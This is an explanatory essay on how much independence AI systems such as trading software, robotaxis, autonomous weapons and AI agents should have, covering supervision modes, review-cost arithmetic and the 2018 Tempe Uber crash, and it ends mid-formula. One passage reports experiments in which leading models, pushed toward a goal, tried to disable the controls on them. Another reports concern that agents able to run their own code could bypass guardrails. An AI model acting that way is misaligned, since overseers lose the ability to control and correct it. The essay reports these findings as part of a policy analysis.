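# Which AI systems should operate independently and which should stay under human supervision

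## What operational and legal independence mean

Many AI systems act without a person approving each step. Software trades shares, cars carry passengers without a driver, and some weapons strike targets that no soldier chose. Whoever uses, buys or regulates such a system has to decide how independently it may act and how people should supervise it. A separate proposal would give AI systems their own legal standing, so that they could own property or be sued.

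Whether a task needs human supervision should depend on whether supervision would improve the outcome, not on how dangerous the task is. A supervisor who reacts too slowly, or who does the job worse than the machine, doesn't make a dangerous task any safer. In an electricity grid, for example, one failure can set off others almost at once. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, assigns the job of stopping such a cascade to full automation because people are physically too slow to act, provided that the automation works within preset safety constraints and has a fallback.

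### A trading system, a taxi and a weapon

Some trading firms make money by reacting first when a share's price moves. Offers at the old price remain for a moment, and the firm whose order reaches the exchange first can take them. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these races for the shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. They used the exchange's message records, which include failed attempts as well as completed trades. They found about one race per minute for each share, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races made up about a fifth of all trading volume. To save time, firms place their computers in the same data centre as the exchange's, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic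 Research. People write the trading software but don't approve each order.

Alphabet's Waymo runs taxis without drivers. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The service had reached 14 cities by then (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On every ride, software determines when the car brakes, turns or gives way around pedestrians and drivers who did not choose to take part.

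The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person switches it on. Its sensors detect heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes if the reading matches a general "target profile", such as a type of military vehicle. Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim therefore triggers the strike, and the user doesn't know precisely what the weapon will hit, or where, or when. Armed forces already use such weapons, typically against incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians.

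### Automated, autonomous and independent

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, uses the example of a car to distinguish "automated" from "autonomous", terms that writers often use interchangeably. Cruise control is automated because it regulates the speed while the driver stays in active control. An autonomous car makes decisions without a driver's input, and may not have a driver.

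Whether a system counts as autonomous depends on the definition. As the essay *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, if autonomy only means acting without an operator, then a washing machine has it, and the term no longer separates autonomous systems from ordinary machines. The essay also discusses a stricter definition, which requires a system to use its own knowledge of the world to put together different courses of action and choose among them in pursuit of a goal. A driverless taxi plausibly meets this definition. A landmine certainly doesn't, yet the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, if unsophisticated ones, because no person decides to set them off.

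*Operational independence* here means a system's freedom to act without a person approving each action, however simple or clever the system is. For decisions about supervision, this is more useful than a stricter definition that requires intelligence, because even a simple device like a land mine can hurt people. The range of options a system can choose from is a separate matter, measured on different scales.

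*Legal independence* is a system's standing in law to own property, make contracts or be sued in its own name. A system can have a lot of operational independence and no legal independence, or vice versa.

Trading software has a great deal of operational independence but no legal independence. In a 2019 Singapore case that Chesterman describes, two firms, Quoine and B2C2, traded cryptocurrencies through software. Because of a defect, Quoine's software carried out seven trades, worth about $12 million, at 250 times the going rate. Quoine tried to reverse them, arguing that the contracts rested on a mistake. At common law, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, so the judge had to decide what B2C2 knew, even though only a program had been involved in the trades. He held that the programs were deterministic and could not know anything. The knowledge that counted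 was that of the programmer who wrote B2C2's software, and he could not have known about a later mistake by Quoine. The contracts made through the software therefore bound the two firms, and Quoine had to pay damages.

A company has legal independence but not operational independence. It can own a factory, sign a lease and lose a lawsuit in its own name, but it can act only through people. Its rights and duties trace back, as Chesterman notes, to the people who created it, and people oversee what it does from day to day. Lawmakers can therefore give legal standing to something that never acts alone, and a firm can run software that acts alone all day without legal standing, so an argument for one kind of independence is not an argument for the other.

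### Three ways to supervise

*Prior approval* means a person must agree before the system acts. A bank transfer that needs a second signature works this way. Engineers often call this a "human in the loop".

In *live monitoring*, the system acts while a person watches and can step in, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. This is usually called "human on the loop", though Chesterman calls it "over the loop".

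*Later review* means that a person checks all or some of the actions after they are done. For example, a manager might check a sample of last month's expense claims after the company has paid them.

Only prior approval takes away operational independence. A system under live monitoring or later review still acts without permission, so a system can be highly independent and closely supervised at once. This clears up something odd in the ICRC's account of weapons. By definition these weapons strike without human intervention, and yet almost all of them, the ICRC reports, have a human operator who supervises in real time and can intervene. Nobody has to approve each shot, but somebody is watching who can cancel or suspend the attack. (Mines are the obvious exception.)

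Later review gets less attention than the other two, but it applies to many everyday decisions. The European Union's data protection regulation allows some fully automated decisions about people, for instance with their explicit consent, and then gives them the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Chesterman thinks requiring a person's approval in advance would have been unrealistic, because it would have outlawed many widespread practices. He also doubts it would have worked, since people who approve a computer's suggestions all day soon start to rubber-stamp them.

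Most real systems mix these forms. Sharma and Pursiainen describe infrastructure that may switch between modes or run several at once. In their scheme, an electricity network could balance its load automatically within milliseconds, run routine maintenance forecasts under live monitoring, and wait for approval before restoring service after a failure. In every mode, people set the goals, the safety limits and the point at which a problem must go to a human. A promise of "human oversight" is therefore vague unless it specifies which form of supervision covers which action.

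### Three different objections

People often object to autonomous systems for different reasons, which Chesterman sorts into three problems: managing risk, the morality of delegating some acts at all, and the legitimacy of public decisions. A remedy for one problem may do nothing to solve another.

Driverless cars show the problem of managing risk. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The software detected her but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It registered the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled that function to avoid erratic driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, had most likely been watching a television show. Many parties could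 be blamed, and existing law gave no clear way to divide the blame among them. Hardly anyone disputes that there should be fewer deaths and that somebody should answer for those that happen, so the remaining work is the practical work of improving the engineering and amending the rules. Trading systems mostly pose the same kind of problem.

Autonomous weapons raise a moral problem that better engineering may never solve. Some scholars expect these weapons to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, since many war crimes come from fatigue, fear or anger, which machines don't have. Even if they are right, many people would still object, because they think a human being should make the decision to kill and answer for it. António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, called the prospect of handing over such decisions "morally repugnant" in 2018. Governments haven't settled the disagreement. In November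 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, as the ICRC (2026) reported with regret.

The problem of legitimacy arises when public authorities use software to make decisions. Chesterman's example is Robo-debt, an Australian programme of 2015 that calculated and collected supposed overpayments of welfare. Its rules were an incomplete version of a complicated law, and it wrongly served debt notices on around one in five people. Accurate decisions would not be enough, though, because a public authority must also reach them lawfully and for relevant reasons. Chesterman remarks that a private employer may choose to hire a man because his name is Jared, but the name should not affect the man's government benefits. Robo-debt was automated in the narrow sense, since it followed fixed rules, so the problem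 can arise even with simple software.

Asking whether supervision would improve the outcome addresses risk directly, but the objection that a person must make the decision regardless of the outcome needs a separate test.

### Refusing full autonomy, and what refusal costs

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for ruling out fully autonomous agents rather than weighing them case by case. It ranks AI agents, meaning software that makes and carries out its own plans, by how much the underlying model controls. At the lowest level, the model has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, it picks tools and decides when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The paper then examines how values such as privacy, safety and security are affected as the level rises.

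Mitchell and colleagues worry mainly about guardrails. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code that an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block its communication with outsiders. An agent that can write and run any code may act in ways that no developer foresaw, including ways that bypass the guardrails. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit at the top level to offset this risk. They accept semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

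This is a serious argument, but it relies on a review of research and product marketing and includes no measured failure rates. It explains how harm could grow with autonomy better than it shows how often that happens. The argument also depends heavily on how full autonomy is defined, and the paper's definitions are inconsistent. Its text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", while its table of levels requires only creating and running new code. A coding assistant that tests its own scripts on a sealed-off computer would therefore count as fully autonomous under the table's definition but not under the text's.

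Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, instead draw the line at a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments, starting with the threat to humanity from a system that replaces the goal people gave it with a harmful one. They support this with experiments in which leading models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. They also reject any expiry date for a ban on such systems, because some of their arguments have no time limit.

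They do address the reply that people are a bottleneck and that progress would be faster without them. They answer that people with nothing left to contribute lose their autonomy and their sense of value. That may be true, but they aren't disputing the gain in speed. They are arguing that it isn't worth the loss, and some people will accept that judgment while others won't.

Neither refusal applies much to the three systems above, because trading software, a driverless taxi and a ship's missile defence all pursue goals that people set for them, and none needs to write itself new code to do its job. Weapons are a partial exception, since Adewumi and colleagues regard even a lethal weapon that only adapts to its surroundings as enough of a threat if nobody responsibly oversees it. They leave developers and others in each field to work out what responsible oversight should consist of, which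 is most of what someone running one of these systems needs to know.

The opposite starting point is the harm caused by withholding autonomy. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year, and Chesterman attributes the vast majority of these deaths to driver error. Many observers expect driverless cars to become far safer than human drivers. If they are right, each year that regulators insist on a human driver leads to avoidable deaths, which are easy to miss because they look like ordinary accidents. But a car that never gets drunk or tired may still make mistakes that no person would, so knowing the share of crashes that drivers cause isn't enough to predict how many crashes a machine would prevent.

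Withholding autonomy also costs money. The online marketplace eBay reportedly settles more than 60 million disputes a year automatically, and assigning a person to each one would be enormously expensive. But a loss to one firm is not always a loss overall. A trading firm that made its orders wait for approval would lose every race to trade first, but another firm would win, and Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill treat these races as a negative aspect of high-frequency trading.

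For systems that pursue goals people have set, it makes more sense to weigh the drawbacks of independence against those of supervision than to start by refusing independence. Assessors should first list what the system decides and what harm an error would do, then check whether a person could notice and correct errors in time. Next, they should look for limits that work without a person and find out whether many such systems could fail together. They should then compare the system's record with that of people doing the same job. Finally, they should ask whether a person must decide regardless of the record, and who will be legally liable for any harm. A system that passes should get its independence in stages, with a way to revoke it.

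## Listing what a system decides and what an error would cost

Running a self-driving taxi involves many decisions, such as when to brake, how to get past roadworks and whether to go out in a storm. An operator can let the software brake on its own but have a person approve the route around the roadworks. Because people can grant independence separately for each decision, an assessment should start by listing the decisions.

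One way to list a system's decisions is by timescale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard for cars, divides driving into split-second corrections to the steering and brakes, manoeuvres such as overtaking, and planning whether, when and where to travel. Decisions in trading and air defence can be divided similarly. The times below are rough, and an assessor should replace them with measured ones.

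| System | Decision | Time available | Worst outcome | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Brake or swerve for an obstacle | About a second | A death | Passengers and people in the street | No |
| Robotaxi | Choose a way past unexpected roadworks | Minutes, once the car has stopped | The car hits a worker | Workers and other road users | Only until the car moves off |
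| Robotaxi | Run the service in a storm | Hours | Many crashes | Passengers and other road users | The operator can recall the cars, but can't undo a crash |
| Trading system | Send one order | Millionths of a second | A bad trade | Mainly the firm | Only until another trader accepts it |
| Trading system | Build up a large holding | Minutes to hours | Losses greater than the firm's capital | The firm, its lenders and its trading partners | Only by selling at whatever price buyers offer |
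| Trading system | Switch on new software | Days | A flood of wrong orders | The firm and other investors | The firm can switch it off, but completed trades usually stand |
| Air defence | Identify an aircraft as hostile | Seconds to minutes | Mistaking an airliner for an attacker | People aboard | Only until launch |
| Air defence | Fire | Seconds | Shooting down an airliner, or letting a missile through | People aboard, or those the system defends | Rarely, after launch |
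| Air defence | Turn on automatic firing in an area | Hours | Several mistaken shootings | Anyone flying nearby | The crew can turn it off, but can't undo a shooting |

A self-driving taxi that brakes late can kill people, and so can a decision to send taxis out in a storm. A person has about a second to correct the braking but hours to reconsider sending the taxis out, so human judgement is much more likely to help with the second decision. Slower decisions also limit the damage that faster ones can do, since taxis kept in the depot during a storm don't have to brake on flooded roads.

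### The driving levels and the operating domain

The best-known scale of independence is SAE International's set of six driving levels, which divide the work between a person and the car.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over after a failure | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
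| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system requests it | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A system's *operating domain* is the set of stated conditions in which it may act. SAE International calls this the "operational design domain". For a car, the conditions include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that may drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A driverless taxi that serves only certain parts of a city is at Level 4, however well it drives there. A Level 5 car could go anywhere a typical driver could.

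SAE International says the levels are not a ranking. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because little can get in their way. A Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs far more capable software. The standard therefore requires an accurate description to include both the level and the operating domain.

A level also reflects what the manufacturer intended, and no set of tests can conclusively establish it. If the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car remains at Level 3, and the sleeper still counts as the person ready to take over. The level shows who is supposed to supervise but not whether the supervision works.

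### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale for AI agents based on the user's role. It illustrates the scale with a single agent that helps to research the effect of generative AI on the American economy, using the same model and tools throughout.

At the first level, the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of a report. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A *consultant* gives feedback while the agent leads, but may have no direct way to take control. An *approver* steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or needs permission for a consequential step. At the fifth level, the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise change what the agent does.

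Because the same agent can work at any of these levels, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice. They separate it from "agency", which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, yet it may run all day without supervision. Another agent may have many powerful tools but consult its user before using them.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission*, for agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. They first assess what an agent can do, which sets the highest level of independence it could have. Then they lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers must redesign the system. They criticise Feng and colleagues for offering no such decision procedure, but their own procedure leaves the hardest step, judging whether the risk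 is acceptable, to a company's existing questionnaires.

The five roles describe how much the user does, so they don't show who would be hurt if the agent made a mistake. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. An agent at the approver level could therefore get every permission from software instead of a person.

### What one overall level hides

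A car that SAE International classes as Level 0 may have automatic emergency braking, which can stop the car without anyone's permission. SAE leaves such features out of its levels because they act only for a moment. Someone who looked only at the level would conclude that the car had no independence, and would miss a decision on which a life may depend.

The opposite happens at Level 4. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car remains at Level 4 because the software does all the driving, even though a person approved this decision. The levels also don't cover the choice of when and where to travel, which a taxi fleet operator may automate too.

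The approver level is the hardest to apply to AI agents. An agent at this level does most things alone and asks before doing anything consequential, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential. One agent might need permission for every payment and another only for payments above $1 million, so an assessor needs a list of each agent's decisions to compare them.

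Averaging risk scores can hide a serious risk among minor ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and the number of people an error could affect. An agent with a 3 for reversibility and a 1 for everything else would average about 1.2, which looks safe. To prevent this, the framework puts an agent in the highest risk tier if it scores 3 on any dimension.

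This improves on a plain average, but it includes some agents that can do very little harm. Liu and colleagues also put every agent at the observer level in the highest tier, which would include the unsupervised calculator. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) more sensibly consider high autonomy viable, even under strict rules, for an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal dashboard, because it can't change any official record. A single tier would group this agent with one that makes payments unsupervised.

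### Reversibility belongs to the action

Safin and Balta argue that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action itself and the practical cost of reversing it, regardless of who authorised it. They rank what agents can do on a five-level scale:

1. working only with the information supplied
2. using safe local tools
3. reading outside sources
4. making changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft
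5. making changes that are costly to undo, such as sending a payment or submitting a final document

A manager's approval makes a wrong payment less likely to go out, but it doesn't make the money any easier to recover. If the manager catches 70% of errors, the other 30% still go through and do as much damage as they would have without approval. Being able to reverse a payment reduces that damage.

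Zheng and colleagues blur this difference at the middle of their scale, where an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible or have some other limit on the harm they can do. They do warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application. In their examples, programmers can reverse the changes an agent saves to a code repository, but not the commands it sends to an industrial chemical process. Even in the code example, if another program immediately runs the new code and deletes customer records, restoring the old code won't bring the records back.

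Designers can often make an action more reversible. Instead of filing a document, an agent can save it as a pending record for a caseworker to amend before submission. A bank could hold a payment for an hour before releasing it.

### When review pays

Suppose a company's agent makes an error in a share p = 1% of its refunds and payments. A reviewer catches a share d = 70% of these errors, called the *catch rate*. L is the loss from an uncaught error after the company has recovered what it can.

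Without review, the average loss per action is p × L. With review, only the uncaught errors cause losses, so the average falls to p × (1 − d) × L. The difference is p × d × L, and review pays when

p × d × L > cost of review + cost of delay.

If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of those errors, reviewing a $200 refund saves $1.40 on average (0.01 × 0.7 × $200). That is less than the cost of a $2 review, even if the review causes no costly delay. Over 1,000 refunds, the company would spend $2,000 to prevent seven errors worth $1,400. Reviewing a $50,000 payment saves $350 on average. The break-even point is about $286, so the company could let the agent handle smaller payments alone.

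That threshold uses an average error rate. If the company can tell that a particular refund has a 5% chance of being wrong, the benefit of review rises to $7 and a review is worthwhile. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a standard version of this rule, the cost-loss model, in which review prevents the whole loss. Under that model, a case goes to a reviewer when its chance of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. If the chance of error is 30%, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss but not when it costs 40%.

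Delay can make a review not worth doing. Reviewing a $500 payment gives a benefit of $3.50, enough to justify a $2 review on a quiet day but not if the wait costs another $2. In air defence, the delay might lead to the loss of the ship. *Queue & AI* (2026) models delay by counting the extra waiting that each minute of a reviewer's time causes for everything else in the queue. As the queue gets busier, a case needs a higher chance of error before it is worth reviewing.

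A reviewer also doesn't have to check everything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed AI-written drafts. Each lookup took 3 minutes, and each missed error wasted 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. A single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, so it was worthwhile if more than about 1.6% of drafts had one. The 32% comes from only 25 faulty drafts, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but a quick check can still be worthwhile when a full one isn't.

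The basic calculation leaves out the harm reviewers can do. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends counting how often reviewers change correct outputs, as well as how often they catch or miss errors. With p at 1% and d at 70%, reviewers prevent seven errors per 1,000 actions. If they also spoil seven correct actions, and each causes the same loss as an error they prevent, the benefit disappears and the company still pays for the review.

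In this calculation, d is zero if the reviewer can't recognise an error, so the review has no value however large the loss. A common rule of thumb omits this condition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and requiring human review for irreversible or high-impact ones. The rule is still a reasonable way to decide where to look first, because irreversible and high-impact actions have a large L.

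### Where the calculation fails

The calculation requires a figure for L, but some losses have no clear upper limit. If one trading error in 1,000 leads to a loss of $100 million, that possibility alone adds $100,000 to the average loss per error. A firm that has never suffered such a loss can only guess how likely or how large it would be. The average is also a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the firm, because a bankrupt firm can't recover the loss in later years. Such a firm would do better to put a hard limit on what the system can lose than to keep refining its estimate of L.

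Small errors can add up because software tends to repeat them. If a faulty rule issues 500 wrong refunds of $200 before anyone notices, the loss is $100,000. Checking one refund in 50 would cost 4 cents per refund, averaged over all refunds, and a reviewer who catches 70% of the wrong refunds they check would discover the fault after about 70 wrong refunds on average. Reviewing a sample afterward can therefore be worth the cost even when approving every refund in advance isn't.

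A second problem is that the people who may be harmed often never agreed to the risk. A company that counts only its own losses will leave out most of the harm to a pedestrian. It could include that harm by putting a price on a life, as public authorities do when they decide which road junctions to rebuild. But those authorities answer to the public, whereas the company would be weighing a stranger's life against what it saves on wages. It also can't compensate someone it has killed, as it could a customer whose refund it wrongly refused. For such harms, a regulator should set the acceptable level of risk, and the company can then use the calculation to find the cheapest way to meet it.

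Nobody knows p, the chance of error, for a new system, but a rough estimate is sometimes enough. A $2 review of a $50,000 payment is worth its cost if p is above about 1 in 17,500, so a company that suspects a rate anywhere near 1% should review the payment. For the $200 refund, the threshold is about 1.4%, so a review is worth its cost if p is 2% but not if it is 1%.

Lonkar points out that after a test with no errors, the upper bound on the risk is still above zero. If errors are independent and equally likely each time, the company would need about 210 correct refunds in a row to be 95% confident that reviewing them costs more than it saves. For the $50,000 payments, it would need about 52,000 correct ones in a row. Even then, the record would apply only to the operating domain where the company collected it. A taxi's record on dry city streets, for example, is weak evidence of how often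 it would make errors on an icy motorway.

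## Testing whether a person could supervise in time

However high the stakes, a supervisor can improve the outcome only if they have time to act, information that reveals the problem and the authority to intervene, and are paying attention at the right moment. The safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash had a clear view of the road and full authority over the car but didn't prevent the crash.

### The crash in Tempe

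The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a test route at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when she was about 107 metres away.

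| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
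| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, and each time the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions. It therefore tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would keep walking across the road.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. (Early coverage gave 1.3 seconds, the figure in the NTSB's preliminary report.) The software then held back from braking for one second, as Uber had intended. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they added this pause to let the software check the hazard or the driver take over. The driver got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent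 the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

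Both kinds of automatic braking were unavailable, so safety depended on the driver. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time. But the driver's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same street one lap earlier.

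The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, but it named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

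### Asking a person before the car brakes

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching human oversight to risk. They rate a system's risk by how much it influences a decision and how serious an error would be. Low-risk systems get live monitoring, riskier ones need prior approval, and at the highest level the system only advises a person, who makes the decision. For driverless cars, they would automate everyday navigation but require human confirmation, or direct human authority, for safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance.

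The Tempe crash shows how little time a person would have to confirm an emergency. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the software registered the emergency, and at that speed it would cover about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car just before it reached Herzberg. If the car had waited half a second for confirmation, it would have hit her at about 25 mph. If it had waited a full second, it would have hit her at about 39 mph, the same speed as in the actual crash. These figures assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. Real brakes take slightly longer, which would leave even less time for confirmation.

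Drivers usually need more than a second to brake for something unexpected. A person asked for confirmation would also have to understand the request and judge whether it was right. Uber's pause came close to testing this proposal, because the car delayed hard braking for a second while a person had the chance to take over. The driver didn't get a request, but one sent 1.2 seconds before impact would have reached her only slightly before she looked up. When she did look up, it was too late to brake in time.

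Prior approval works best when doing nothing is safe. For example, money stays in the account if nobody approves a payment. But a car that needs approval for emergency braking hits the pedestrian if nobody gives it, so it would be safer to let the car brake immediately and allow the driver to override it.

Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review causes delays and can hinder urgent decisions. But they prescribe more human involvement as the possible harm grows, even when nobody could act in time, because their risk ratings don't include the time available for review. Their approach makes more sense for bank loans, one of their main examples. A loan officer can take an hour to find out that an applicant has recently changed jobs, and the applicant loses little by waiting.

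Live monitoring could have worked in Tempe, even though prior approval couldn't. A driver watching the road would have had at least 2 seconds to react, instead of 1.2, because they wouldn't have had to wait for the software to detect an emergency.

### Why supervisors stop paying attention

Uber's driver broke the company's ban on phone use at the wheel, but the NTSB also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system too little because it rarely fails. A related problem, *automation bias*, is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, even when other evidence contradicts it.

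In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. As the automation improves, operators get less practice, yet the cases left to them are the rarest and hardest. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

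In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how often people notice an automated system's failures. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a 2010 review of such research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't reliably prevent either. Complacency appeared mainly when people had other tasks at the same time.

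About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining driver had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year, so it had good reason to expect others to do the same.

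After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that alert drivers who look away for several seconds. The NTSB considered the second person and the cameras a start. These measures are more promising than telling drivers to concentrate, but Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so its later record would be weak evidence of how well the measures work on faster roads.

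A more reliable system can improve overall safety even if it makes its supervisor less attentive. Suppose an upgrade cuts a system's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, while the share of errors the supervisor catches falls from 70% to 35%. Uncaught errors drop from 0.3% of actions to 0.065%. But the errors the supervisor catches also drop, from 0.7% of actions to 0.035%, so supervision provides a twentieth of its earlier benefit. A company that keeps the same supervisor after the upgrade may be paying for a check that now prevents few errors.

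### Five hundred approvals a day

Prior approval can fail in an office too, even when no single decision is urgent. Suppose an employee must review 500 of a system's actions a day. At 30 seconds each, this takes four hours and ten minutes, without breaks or difficult cases. If 1% of the actions are wrong, an employee who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time but let through five errors a day.

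That makes it tempting to hurry. At 10 seconds each, the same approvals take less than an hour and a half, and the company's records still show that a person approved every action. People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another are also tempted to hurry.

If hurrying cuts the catch rate from 70% to 35%, the smallest payment that justifies a $2 review doubles from about $286 to about $571. The company could instead have the employee review only the 100 most consequential actions. In the same four hours and ten minutes, the employee could spend two and a half minutes on each, enough to open the invoice and compare the bank details. This works only if the company can tell which actions matter most, so it should also check a random sample of the others afterwards.

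### When a person improves on the machine

People sometimes improve an automated system's decisions. To find out when, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments that each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), found that on average the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

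Across the experiments, combining people with AI tended to improve results when people were better than the AI alone, and to worsen them when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

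This is a strong reason not to assume that a human check helps, but it doesn't settle every case. The experiments mostly measured average performance, whereas a supervisor may be there to stop one rare disaster. A reviewer who makes a few small decisions worse but stops one ruinous payment is worth having. On the other hand, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so people probably have the advantage in fewer tasks now.

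A supervisor's errors also need to differ from the system's. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a standard result about software reliability to AI systems that write and test code. Let b be the chance that the system makes an error in a particular case, and t the chance that the reviewer misses the error. Averaged over all cases, the share of actions with an uncaught error is

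average b × average t + Cov(b, t).

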